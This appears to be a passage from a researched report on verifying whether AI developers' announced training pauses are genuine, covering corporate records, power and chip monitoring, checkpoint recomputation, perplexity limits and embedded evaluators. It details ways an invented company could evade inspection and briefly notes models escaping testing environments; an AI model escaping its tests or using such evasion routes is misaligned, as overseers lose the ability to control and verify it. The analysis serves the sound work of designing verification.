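Inventories are useful because an agency lists a project whether or not doing so embarrasses the supplier, but they are also incomplete. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reported that federal law enforcement agencies were not fulfilling the inventory's purpose, and that the Justice Department's disclosures for 2022 took up one page and listed a single use by the FBI. The department's 2025 inventory had 315 entries, but according to FEDagent's *DOJ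 Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the department acknowledged that it was incomplete and that some information had been withheld. Rekognition's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that an agency does not use it.

A more serious allegation against Amazon has weaker evidence. Charles Forrest, a former employee, claimed in a UK employment tribunal case that the company had sold Rekognition to British police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that documents from his case described the technology as already running against millions of police mugshots in the UK's Police National Database. Use on that scale could well breach even the narrow wording.

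But the publication had not verified the documents, and it thought some of their claims were too broad because they treated any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. A former employee's written claim is still an allegation after he files it with a tribunal. An email between Amazon's sales staff and the police would be stronger evidence if Amazon had produced it or a witness had confirmed it under oath. Amazon first stressed that its moratorium was not a legal obligation, which did not help its case, and then denied outright that it had broken the moratorium.

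### IBM's "general purpose" software

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, IBM (2020) told members of the US Congress in a letter that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, added that IBM opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

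News reports made the promise sound broader than it did in IBM's letter to Congress. *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM would no longer "offer, develop, or research" the technology. The letter mentions neither development nor research, though the company may have told reporters more.

TechSpot found that Krishna's post about the letter had disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022. A scan of the letter is still on another organisation's site. It is almost certainly genuine, because it contains the same sentences that Peters quoted in 2020.

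In the summer of 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. According to the government's contract notice, which Wilding used in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM would start with fingerprints, go on to faces for immigration purposes, and finish with "facial matching for law enforcement". The system would compare one person's photograph with a whole database, a method called one-to-many matching.

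A notice of a signed contract is much stronger evidence of a plan than a memo, because both sides have committed themselves, though it can still contain mistakes. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* reports that the notice for the IBM contract originally listed its value as £65.6 million.

IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the Home Office system could not take in video, which it would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. Biometric Update points out that IBM had used the phrase "general purpose" in a policy paper without defining it, so it is unclear what IBM had promised to stop. A system built for a single ministry arguably falls outside the term.

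IBM's statement from September 2020 is harder to reconcile with the contract. Wilding quotes the company, which was then arguing for export controls, as calling one-to-many matching the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or other violations". IBM was not promising never to build such a system, but a reader of that statement would not have expected it to sell one to a police and immigration service three years later.

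IBM's 2023 Home Office contract is weak evidence that its June 2020 letter was insincere. Fujitsu won an earlier contract for the matching technology in 2018, and reports that the Home Office wanted a new supplier emerged only in 2023, according to ID Tech Wire's *IBM Selected to Take Over UK Home Office's Biometric Project* (2023). IBM's managers are therefore very unlikely to have been counting on that business when the letter was written.

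In August 2020, two months after the letter, the Home Office signed a smaller but more revealing deal, a £7 million contract with IBM for a new police data service. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM would supply the platform through which police could search for matches using the Police National Database's biometric algorithm. Governments usually take months to award contracts of this size, so some of IBM's staff were probably working on the bid when Krishna signed the letter.

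Even this does not quite contradict what Krishna said. The matching algorithm belonged to the police database, and he had said only that IBM no longer offered its own software. He had also opposed the use of other vendors' facial recognition, but only for purposes such as mass surveillance and racial profiling, and IBM could deny that a police search service was one of them. He may not have known about the bid, which would have been small for IBM. But members of Congress who read that IBM was leaving the field would probably have wanted to know that it was about to help British police search biometric records.

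### The report that OpenAI might pause Sora

Documents from the leading AI developers have so far revealed less about announced pauses. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal obtained a note in which Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI's staff to improve ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects such as advertising and a personal assistant. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* cites another Journal report that OpenAI might pause Sora, its video-generating app.

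Altman had the authority to decide this, but "might" describes an option. Tangermann's account also doesn't make clear whether the idea came from Altman's note or from somebody describing discussions inside the company. Within days, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in Sora, according to a side item in CDP Institute's *IBM to resume facial recognition*. OpenAI would have been less likely to sign such a deal if it had already decided to shelve the app, though large companies sometimes negotiate a partnership in one department while another is planning cuts.

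The report would therefore be weak evidence that any later statement about Sora was dishonest, even a statement that OpenAI had no plans to pause the app.

The "code red" note shows that OpenAI delays projects for commercial reasons. A company could later describe such a delay as a safety measure. Nothing in the note suggests that OpenAI did this with its 2026 pauses, which came more than seven months later. An investigator with access to OpenAI's files should still look for delays that managers approved before the safety incident that supposedly caused them.

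### What lawsuits might bring out

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

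So far the case has added little to the evidence about internal plans. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs rely on two things the public already knew about: the executives' own warnings about AI and recent incidents in which models escaped from their testing environments.

That could change if the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The suit concerns the danger of building these systems and does not depend on whether anyone lied about a pause. But a company might well argue that a court order is unnecessary because it already stops when it needs to. The nonprofits would then have good reason to request records of when it stopped, what it exempted and who approved the restart.

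The public might still see very little. A judge could dismiss the suit early, which seems quite possible because the plaintiffs are asking a state court to freeze much of an industry's research. Companies also routinely ask judges to keep trade secrets confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could read a training schedule that the public never sees. Documents tend to become public when a party files them to support an argument or shows them to a witness at trial, and that can take years.

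Florida's case against OpenAI may be a more promising source. The state's attorney general sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

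So OpenAI was publicly citing a pause in response to a request for a court order. It restarted the paused training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. If its lawyers rely on the pause in court, Florida can reasonably ask what OpenAI's managers had planned in September, including whether they already had a restart date. The request for a court order was still pending in mid-November.

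### Why these cases give no rate

Documents that contradict a company's announcements are more likely to become public than documents that match them, so counting the public ones can't show that most announcements are misleading. An employee may think it worth risking her job to leak a memo that contradicts her employer's public statement, but she has no such reason to leak one that matches it, and few editors would publish it.

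Microsoft's case shows how little attention a company gets for keeping to its announcement. In June 2020, it announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a law on the subject. When Wilding asked about this three years later, the company pointed to a policy that still prohibited use by state and local police in the US. He gave Microsoft one paragraph at the end of an article about IBM. The public rule had survived, though Microsoft's internal plans might look different.

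Published cases can overstate how often announcements contradict internal plans if documents are more likely to become public when they reveal a contradiction. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies make 1,000 announcements and 100 of them contradict internal plans. A revealing document becomes public in 20% of those 100 cases but in only 1% of the other 900. The public then sees 20 contradictions and nine matches, so contradictions make up 69% of the published cases, although the true rate is 10%.

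An investigator could correct for this if she knew how much more often contradictions come out than matches:

true odds of a contradiction = odds among published cases ÷ relative chance of publication

Here the published cases include 20 contradictions and 9 matches, and a contradiction is 20 times as likely as a match to become public, so the true odds of a contradiction are 1 to 9, or a rate of 10%. If contradictions were only five times as likely to become public, the true rate would be about 31%. If they were 100 times as likely, it would be about 2%. Nobody knows how the two likelihoods compare for AI companies.

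The bias also depends on how the documents surfaced, and leaks are probably the most biased. In court, a plaintiff picks the most damaging emails, but the defendant can respond with others that help its case. Government inventories and contract notices depend less on anyone's wish to embarrass a company, though they cover only what governments use or buy.

Some distortions make companies look better than they are. Managers who are planning something that would look bad may avoid writing it down, or share the file only with a few people who won't leak it. Companies also leak documents that flatter them. To estimate how often announcements match internal plans, a researcher would have to choose a set of announcements before knowing how any of them turned out, then obtain the internal records for every one.

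## Whether a training pause can be seen in computing and power use

Leaks, lawsuits and contract notices reveal only the records that somebody had a reason or a duty to disclose. The data centres where developers train and run their models are harder to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a model or running one to answer customers' questions.

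### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates how much electricity the computing equipment at each large site can use. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Anthropic, as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

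Estimates of a data centre's power capacity usually start with satellite photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and adjust for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

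The method can also produce large errors. Epoch's analysts first estimated one Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They now expect about 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site they estimate at 100 MW probably has a capacity between about 70 and 140 MW.

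Epoch AI also warns that its figures show capacity, not the power a site is using, and that one site can run many jobs for different users. Satellite images are therefore more useful for checking a promise to stop building than a promise to stop training. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin data centre, and Epoch could illustrate the halt with a satellite image.

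Sales records have similar limits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used company accounts, analysts and press reports to estimate that the world's AI chips had a combined computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A large order suggests that a company expects to need more computing. But Epoch assumes that chips enter use about three months after sale, so a company could begin and end a six-week pause before its latest purchases were in use.

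Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and SpaceX, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of the Colossus 2 data center. Even an accurate reading of the site's total power use would not show Anthropic's share.

New Carlisle grew from about 910 MW in March to 1,037 MW by November, when Anthropic postponed a pretraining run. This growth is almost no evidence of whether the postponement was real, because Amazon must have begun the building work long before.

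### A stopped run that leaves the meter unchanged

Suppose Northgate, the invented company, has a site that uses 100 MW. A server with eight H100 chips needs about 11.6 kW, including its share of the other computing equipment, so the site holds roughly 8,600 servers. Northgate uses 15 MW for a training run, enough for about 1,300 servers with 10,000 chips, and the other 85 MW to serve customers.

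On 2 March, Northgate does stop the run. It has more customers than it can comfortably serve, so it switches the 10,000 chips to handling their requests the same day.

| | 1 March | 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 15 MW | 0 MW |
| Service to customers | 85 MW | 100 MW |
| Reading on the site's meter | 100 MW | 100 MW |

A training pause would not be visible to the electricity company or by satellite if the developer moved the computing to other work. OpenAI's figures for August show such a shift on a smaller scale, with other RL work using most of the computing that the company withheld from Astra.

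If Northgate left the chips idle instead, the reading would fall by somewhat less than 15 MW, because idle servers still use some power. The electricity company could see this fall, but Epoch's analysts, who estimate capacity from cooling equipment, could not. A repair or a week of low customer demand could also cause the fall.

Power readings can help an observer judge whether a company has paused training, mostly when they drop. Suppose she thinks a company that has paused has a 90% chance of keeping its chips busy and a 10% chance of leaving them idle. If the company has not paused, she puts the chance of a steady reading at 98% and of a drop at 2%. A steady reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, so it is very weak evidence against a pause. A drop has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, which is decent evidence for one. A company that left its chips idle could share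 its meter readings to help convince outsiders that it had paused.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference. This breakdown helps in looking for a training pause, but a short one would still be very hard to see. If reinforcement learning takes 15% of a company's computing, halting it for two weeks would reduce the company's total use over three months by only about 2%, and outside estimates are rarely that precise.

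More frequent power readings might help detect pretraining. Thousands of chips often calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, which can make a site's power use rise and fall every few seconds. A monthly bill doesn't show these swings, but a fast meter on the right part of the building might. However, site operators have good reasons to smooth out the swings, because they strain the electrical grid.

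### Why reinforcement learning resembles ordinary service

Most of the pauses in the summer of 2026 concerned RL, which is harder to recognise than pretraining because much of an RL run is inference. When a customer asks a chatbot to repair a program, the chips do almost the same calculation as when the model attempts a repair task in training.

Suppose 8,000 of Northgate's 10,000 training chips run the model to generate attempts at tasks, and the other 2,000 use the scores of those attempts to adjust the model's weights. An inspector who watched any of the 8,000 would see a model receiving requests and producing text, just as on the chips that serve customers.

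RL can be told apart from serving customers by how often the weights change. After each adjustment, the 2,000 chips have to send new weights to the 8,000, which would otherwise keep writing attempts with an outdated model. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a full copy is a terabyte. An RL run might send out new copies many times a day, while a model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. An inspector checking whether RL had stopped would therefore look for changing weights rather than busy chips.

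Northgate could make this harder to see. Engineers sometimes train a small add-on to a model without changing the original weights, and they would then need to send only the add-on. Northgate could also keep the weights fixed throughout the pause, have the model write millions of attempts labelled "evaluation", and train on the saved attempts when the pause ends. Training would have stopped, but Northgate would have done much of the work for the next run during the pause. Only a rule on how a company may use text its models produce during a pause would address this, and an inspector would have to track the saved attempts for months to enforce it.

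### Chip logs and saved checkpoints

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes a way to check how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally record the weights in their memory, developers would keep enough information to prove how they produced those weights, and authorities would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

For the first part, a chip can calculate a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a hash, and save it with the time instead of storing the whole model. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. An inspector who visits Northgate in April could ask for the hashes from 3 March and 30 March and compare them with the hash of the finished model that Northgate says it was serving. If they match, those chips were not training that model at those moments. If the hashes keep changing, Northgate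 would need to explain why.

Logging the weights on a chip relies on hardware that its owner cannot tamper with, but the owner keeps the chip in its own building for years. The owner could also disguise the weights by scrambling them or splitting them between chips in an unusual way, so that the log records something that looks harmless.

For the second part of the scheme, developers can use checkpoints, the copies of a model that they already save during training in case a machine fails. The inspector would check them as follows:

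1. Northgate gives her a list of its checkpoints, with the training data and settings it used between each one and the next.
2. She picks some of these intervals at random, after Northgate has committed itself to the list.
3. For each one, she starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training and sees whether she arrives at the later one.

She can do this at a small fraction of the original cost. If the run has 1,000 intervals and she repeats 20, she uses about 2% of the computing. If Northgate has falsified 100 of the 1,000, the chance that she finds at least one is

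1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. If it has falsified only one, her chance is 2%.

Her results will not match perfectly, because chips round their numbers and can add them in a different order each time. She has to allow a small margin of difference, and a dishonest company can try to hide discrepancies within that margin. RL is harder to check because the model's attempts involve chance and may depend on replies from software tools. Northgate would have to save all the attempts and replies as well.

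Checkpoints can also provide evidence about a pause. Suppose Northgate says it restarted on 13 April from the checkpoint it saved on 2 March. By 20 April the model has gone through 40,000 further rounds of adjustment, but the chips assigned to it can complete only 5,000 a day, or 35,000 in seven days. Either Northgate used more chips than it declared or it did some of the training during the pause.

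Recomputing shows that a company carried out the training it declared, but to confirm a pause, the inspector has to account for all the chips and show that none did other training. At a site with 10,000 chips, a six-week pause amounts to 420,000 chip-days. Even if Northgate can show that 410,000 of them went to customers, evaluations or repairs, the remaining 10,000 could have kept about 240 chips training throughout, which is too few for a large run but enough for useful experiments.

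She would also have to test the customer work, perhaps by rerunning a sample of requests on the declared model and checking whether the replies match. She would need access to private conversations or a machine that could check them without showing them to her.

### Watching the network

Inspectors could instead monitor the data that passes between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a scheme that uses network taps, devices that copy data from a cable. Inspectors would seal the taps so that tampering left traces, attach one to every AI chip or every server, and have them save random samples of the traffic. They could then test whether the samples fit the work the company had declared.

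Taps on individual chips would reveal the most, but the paper describes them as very difficult to install because the chips' fastest connections run inside the server. Taps between servers are more practical but reveal less. Northgate's 100 MW site would need about 8,600 of them at one per server. The inspector would also have to rule out significant side channels, such as an undeclared cable that bypasses the taps.

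Inspectors could also use the same scheme to test directly whether the chips are idle. If they can upload data through the taps, they may be able to verify that most of the site's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers, at a given time. A company can't compress random numbers to make room for a model, so a chip whose memory is full of them has little space for training. But the company would have to give up the income from those chips, and Northgate would probably rather use them to serve customers.

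Another proposal would let a company run a model but not train it in the ordinary way. When a model answers, data passes through its layers from first to last. Ordinary training also sends corrections backward through the layers to work out how to adjust each weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes putting the early layers on one group of chips and the later layers on another, with a network that carries data only from the first group to the second, so corrections cannot get back to the early layers.

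This check would probably need custom networking equipment, and the paper does not settle how easily a company could fool it. It would work better against pretraining than against RL. Northgate's 8,000 chips that write attempts would pass because they only produce answers. Only the 2,000 chips that adjust the weights would fail, and Northgate could put those at another site and send the new weights in from there.

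Less intrusive signs are weaker. The paper rates the chance of recognising a workload from the traffic inside servers as medium, with under a year of development, but notes that training and inference both divide work between neighbouring chips, so the traffic may not distinguish them. It rates the chance of recognising training by its size as low. Large training runs stand out because they use thousands of chips for many days, but a government that controls the whole site, or a company that runs its own data centre, can split a run into smaller jobs that look innocent.

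The amount of computing in use may be more useful evidence when the developer rents it. Amazon can presumably tell how many of its chips Anthropic is using and how much data passes between them, without reading the contents. SpaceX both rents computing to Anthropic and competes with it, so it would have a motive to expose a sham pause. It might also have a motive to falsely allege one, and rental contracts probably forbid it to disclose what it sees.

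### Declared inventories

All these methods fail if a company trains somewhere the inspector doesn't know about. She needs a list of every chip, with its location and user, and a way to test whether the list is complete.

She could start with public data. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database of sites covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 78%). It mostly leaves out sites under about 100 MW, which are harder to find but can still host a serious training run. Northgate's used only 15 MW. Epoch also notes that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

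Sales records offer an independent check on a developer's declared chip count, because a handful of companies design most AI chips. If Nvidia has sold Northgate 80,000 chips and Northgate declares 70,000, the inspector can ask about the other 10,000. But if a worldwide inventory missed only 1% of a stock equal to 15 million H100s, the missing chips would be enough for 15 runs the size of Northgate's.

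A pause is easier to check at one company than across the whole world. A company would find it very hard to hide 10,000 chips from its own accountants, landlords and engineers, and most companies would have little reason to try when they could label the work as something other than training. An inspector checking one company's announced pause should probably worry less about secret buildings than about how the company classifies work in its known ones.

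### Anthropic's call for verification

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It said it expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". The Anthropic Institute, the company's research body, would help build systems for developers to check that others had stopped.

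Anthropic distinguished verifying a pause from detecting violations, which is a lower standard. Finding one secret training run would prove a violation, but to verify a pause, developers would need confidence that no rival was still training, including in other countries. The company thought even detection would be much harder than for other technologies, because training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a developer that cheats could take the lead.

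The essay's precedent was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their sites, count the missiles and watch their destruction. An AI company that pauses training keeps its chips and goes on using them, so a pause would probably be harder to verify. Anthropic acknowledged that such arrangements had taken decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

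Anthropic's offer required little of it in June, because the company wrote of what it would do "if such systems existed", and nobody can meet that condition until they do. The pretraining run it postponed in November, without waiting for verification, is therefore better evidence of its plans. Its share prospectus was also more cautious than its public appeals. According to the prospectus, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

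Still, Anthropic had a reasonable argument for working on verification first. If two rivals could check each other's chips, each would have less reason to fear that the other was using the pause to get ahead.

### Pachocki's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers measure the models themselves. In his OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 onward. He suggested that developers agree on a limit, based partly on this measure, and not exceed it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

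The measure is perplexity, which depends on the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives the cube root of 64, which is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. A score of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

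OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss that engineers try to reduce in pretraining. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The table converts the main published figures, assuming they also use natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column gives the constant probability per token that would produce the same score.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
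|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argued that new abilities have appeared as the number fell, and that nobody could have predicted which ones. He also thought AI might produce a rush of improvements in pretraining methods as early as 2027. A limit on chips or electricity would not catch those improvements, because a better method gets more from the same machines. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made a similar argument for the measure in a comment that thezvi quotes.

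Perplexity has a serious gap as a test of the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced, because it measures pretraining and the summer's pauses mainly concerned RL. A company could continue RL throughout a supposed pause without changing its model's perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity.

thezvi noted that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The company's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 even used less computing for pretraining than the model before it. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

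Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model divides the three-token text into six shorter tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, which is half the first model's score even though it predicted the text no better.

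Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte instead. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to six bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. If the text takes up 12 bytes, both models score 0.5 bits per byte, however they divide the text.

The lowest possible score is also unknown, because no model can predict every choice a writer makes. If the floor were a log-perplexity of 0.60, a model at 0.80 could improve by at most 0.20. A fall to 0.70 would halve the remaining gap, and a further fall of only 0.05 would halve it again. If developers agreed on evenly spaced limits, each step could therefore allow a bigger jump in ability than the last.

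International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify what milestone would allow developers to go past a limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the example of a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but this is still vague without a definition of what the successor must achieve.

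Few people can check even the published figures. OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code, which it kept out of training. Keeping the code private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but it also stops most outsiders from repeating the test. Microsoft has access to the test set and uses the same tokenizer, so it could report a comparable score for MAI-2 Base, but it did not say that it had retested OpenAI's models. Ordinary customers cannot retest them, because the models they use have had later training and OpenAI does not give them Astra's log probabilities.

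thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He accepted that Anthropic might have to wait until at least 14 December, when the restrictions on its public statements after its share sale were due to end. Its silence in November is therefore poor evidence that it had something to hide.

Publishing scores would not be enough to enforce a limit, because a score of 0.72 shows only that a company has a model at least that good. Northgate could submit a checkpoint from March while keeping a stronger model on another machine. OpenAI had an incentive to show its best work when it published its figures voluntarily, but a company under a binding limit would want to look weaker than it was. The tester would therefore have to choose the checkpoint herself, from inside the company's systems.

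## Evaluators given access inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a company, with access to its systems and staff. They could in principle read the schedule for a pause and the order that ended it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators in during the autumn of 2026, though neither did so mainly to have its pauses checked.

METR and Redwood Research had already each sent a researcher into OpenAI that summer for a pilot review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review overlapped with nearly all of the two weeks when OpenAI probably paused its RL. But the researchers had come to test the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary, so the public learned nothing about the pause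 from their visit. They also had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported to them.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had started to give METR "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

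OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Company and evaluator | Who enters | How long | What they may see | Who publishes | What the company may redact |
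|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | From October 2026, end unknown | Most of what its risk assessment staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people | Four months | Code, data, RL results and checkpoints for agreed models and periods, plus approved staff | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
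| OpenAI and METR | Unknown | Unknown | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from one large RL run | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Transluce | People OpenAI has approved | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
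| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | The internal workings of models, including during training | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unknown |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous, and no other evaluator there has the same terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does.

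The companies also differ in how freely they let evaluators talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI has selected, although Apollo can suggest names.

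OpenAI's current terms are still better than its old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with earlier assessors, which required them to get written approval before publishing anything and classed the contract terms themselves as confidential. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). By November, Apollo and Transluce could tell the public what they would not be allowed to see, which makes it much easier to judge how much their findings are worth.

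### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI signed

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed 33 days later. OpenAI took 65 days to announce its agreements, which give evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

The strongest evidence on this point comes from Transluce, which had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI but wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI similarly acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes OpenAI's own footnote in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

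Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said none could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but he concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI had presented them as support for a weaker promise it had made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company described that promise as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might plausibly have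 kept this promise, but he took its silence about Altman's commitment as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The claim about standards is only partly convincing. AVERI, an auditing institute led by a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had already published a framework with four levels of assurance, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under another published standard. Still, there is no common standard, as Anthropic has also acknowledged. But Altman could have offered employee-level access without one, since OpenAI already knows what its employees can see.

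The second part of the reply is stronger. OpenAI called this a first phase, and Transluce says the two have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Altman gave no deadline for his pledge, so at the end of November 2026 it was unmet but not clearly broken.

It's harder to say whether Altman meant the pledge when he made it in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September, ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. By naming areas for assessment, OpenAI was already considering something more limited than an employee's general access. But it may have reached that position after Altman spoke, once its lawyers and security staff had considered his offer.

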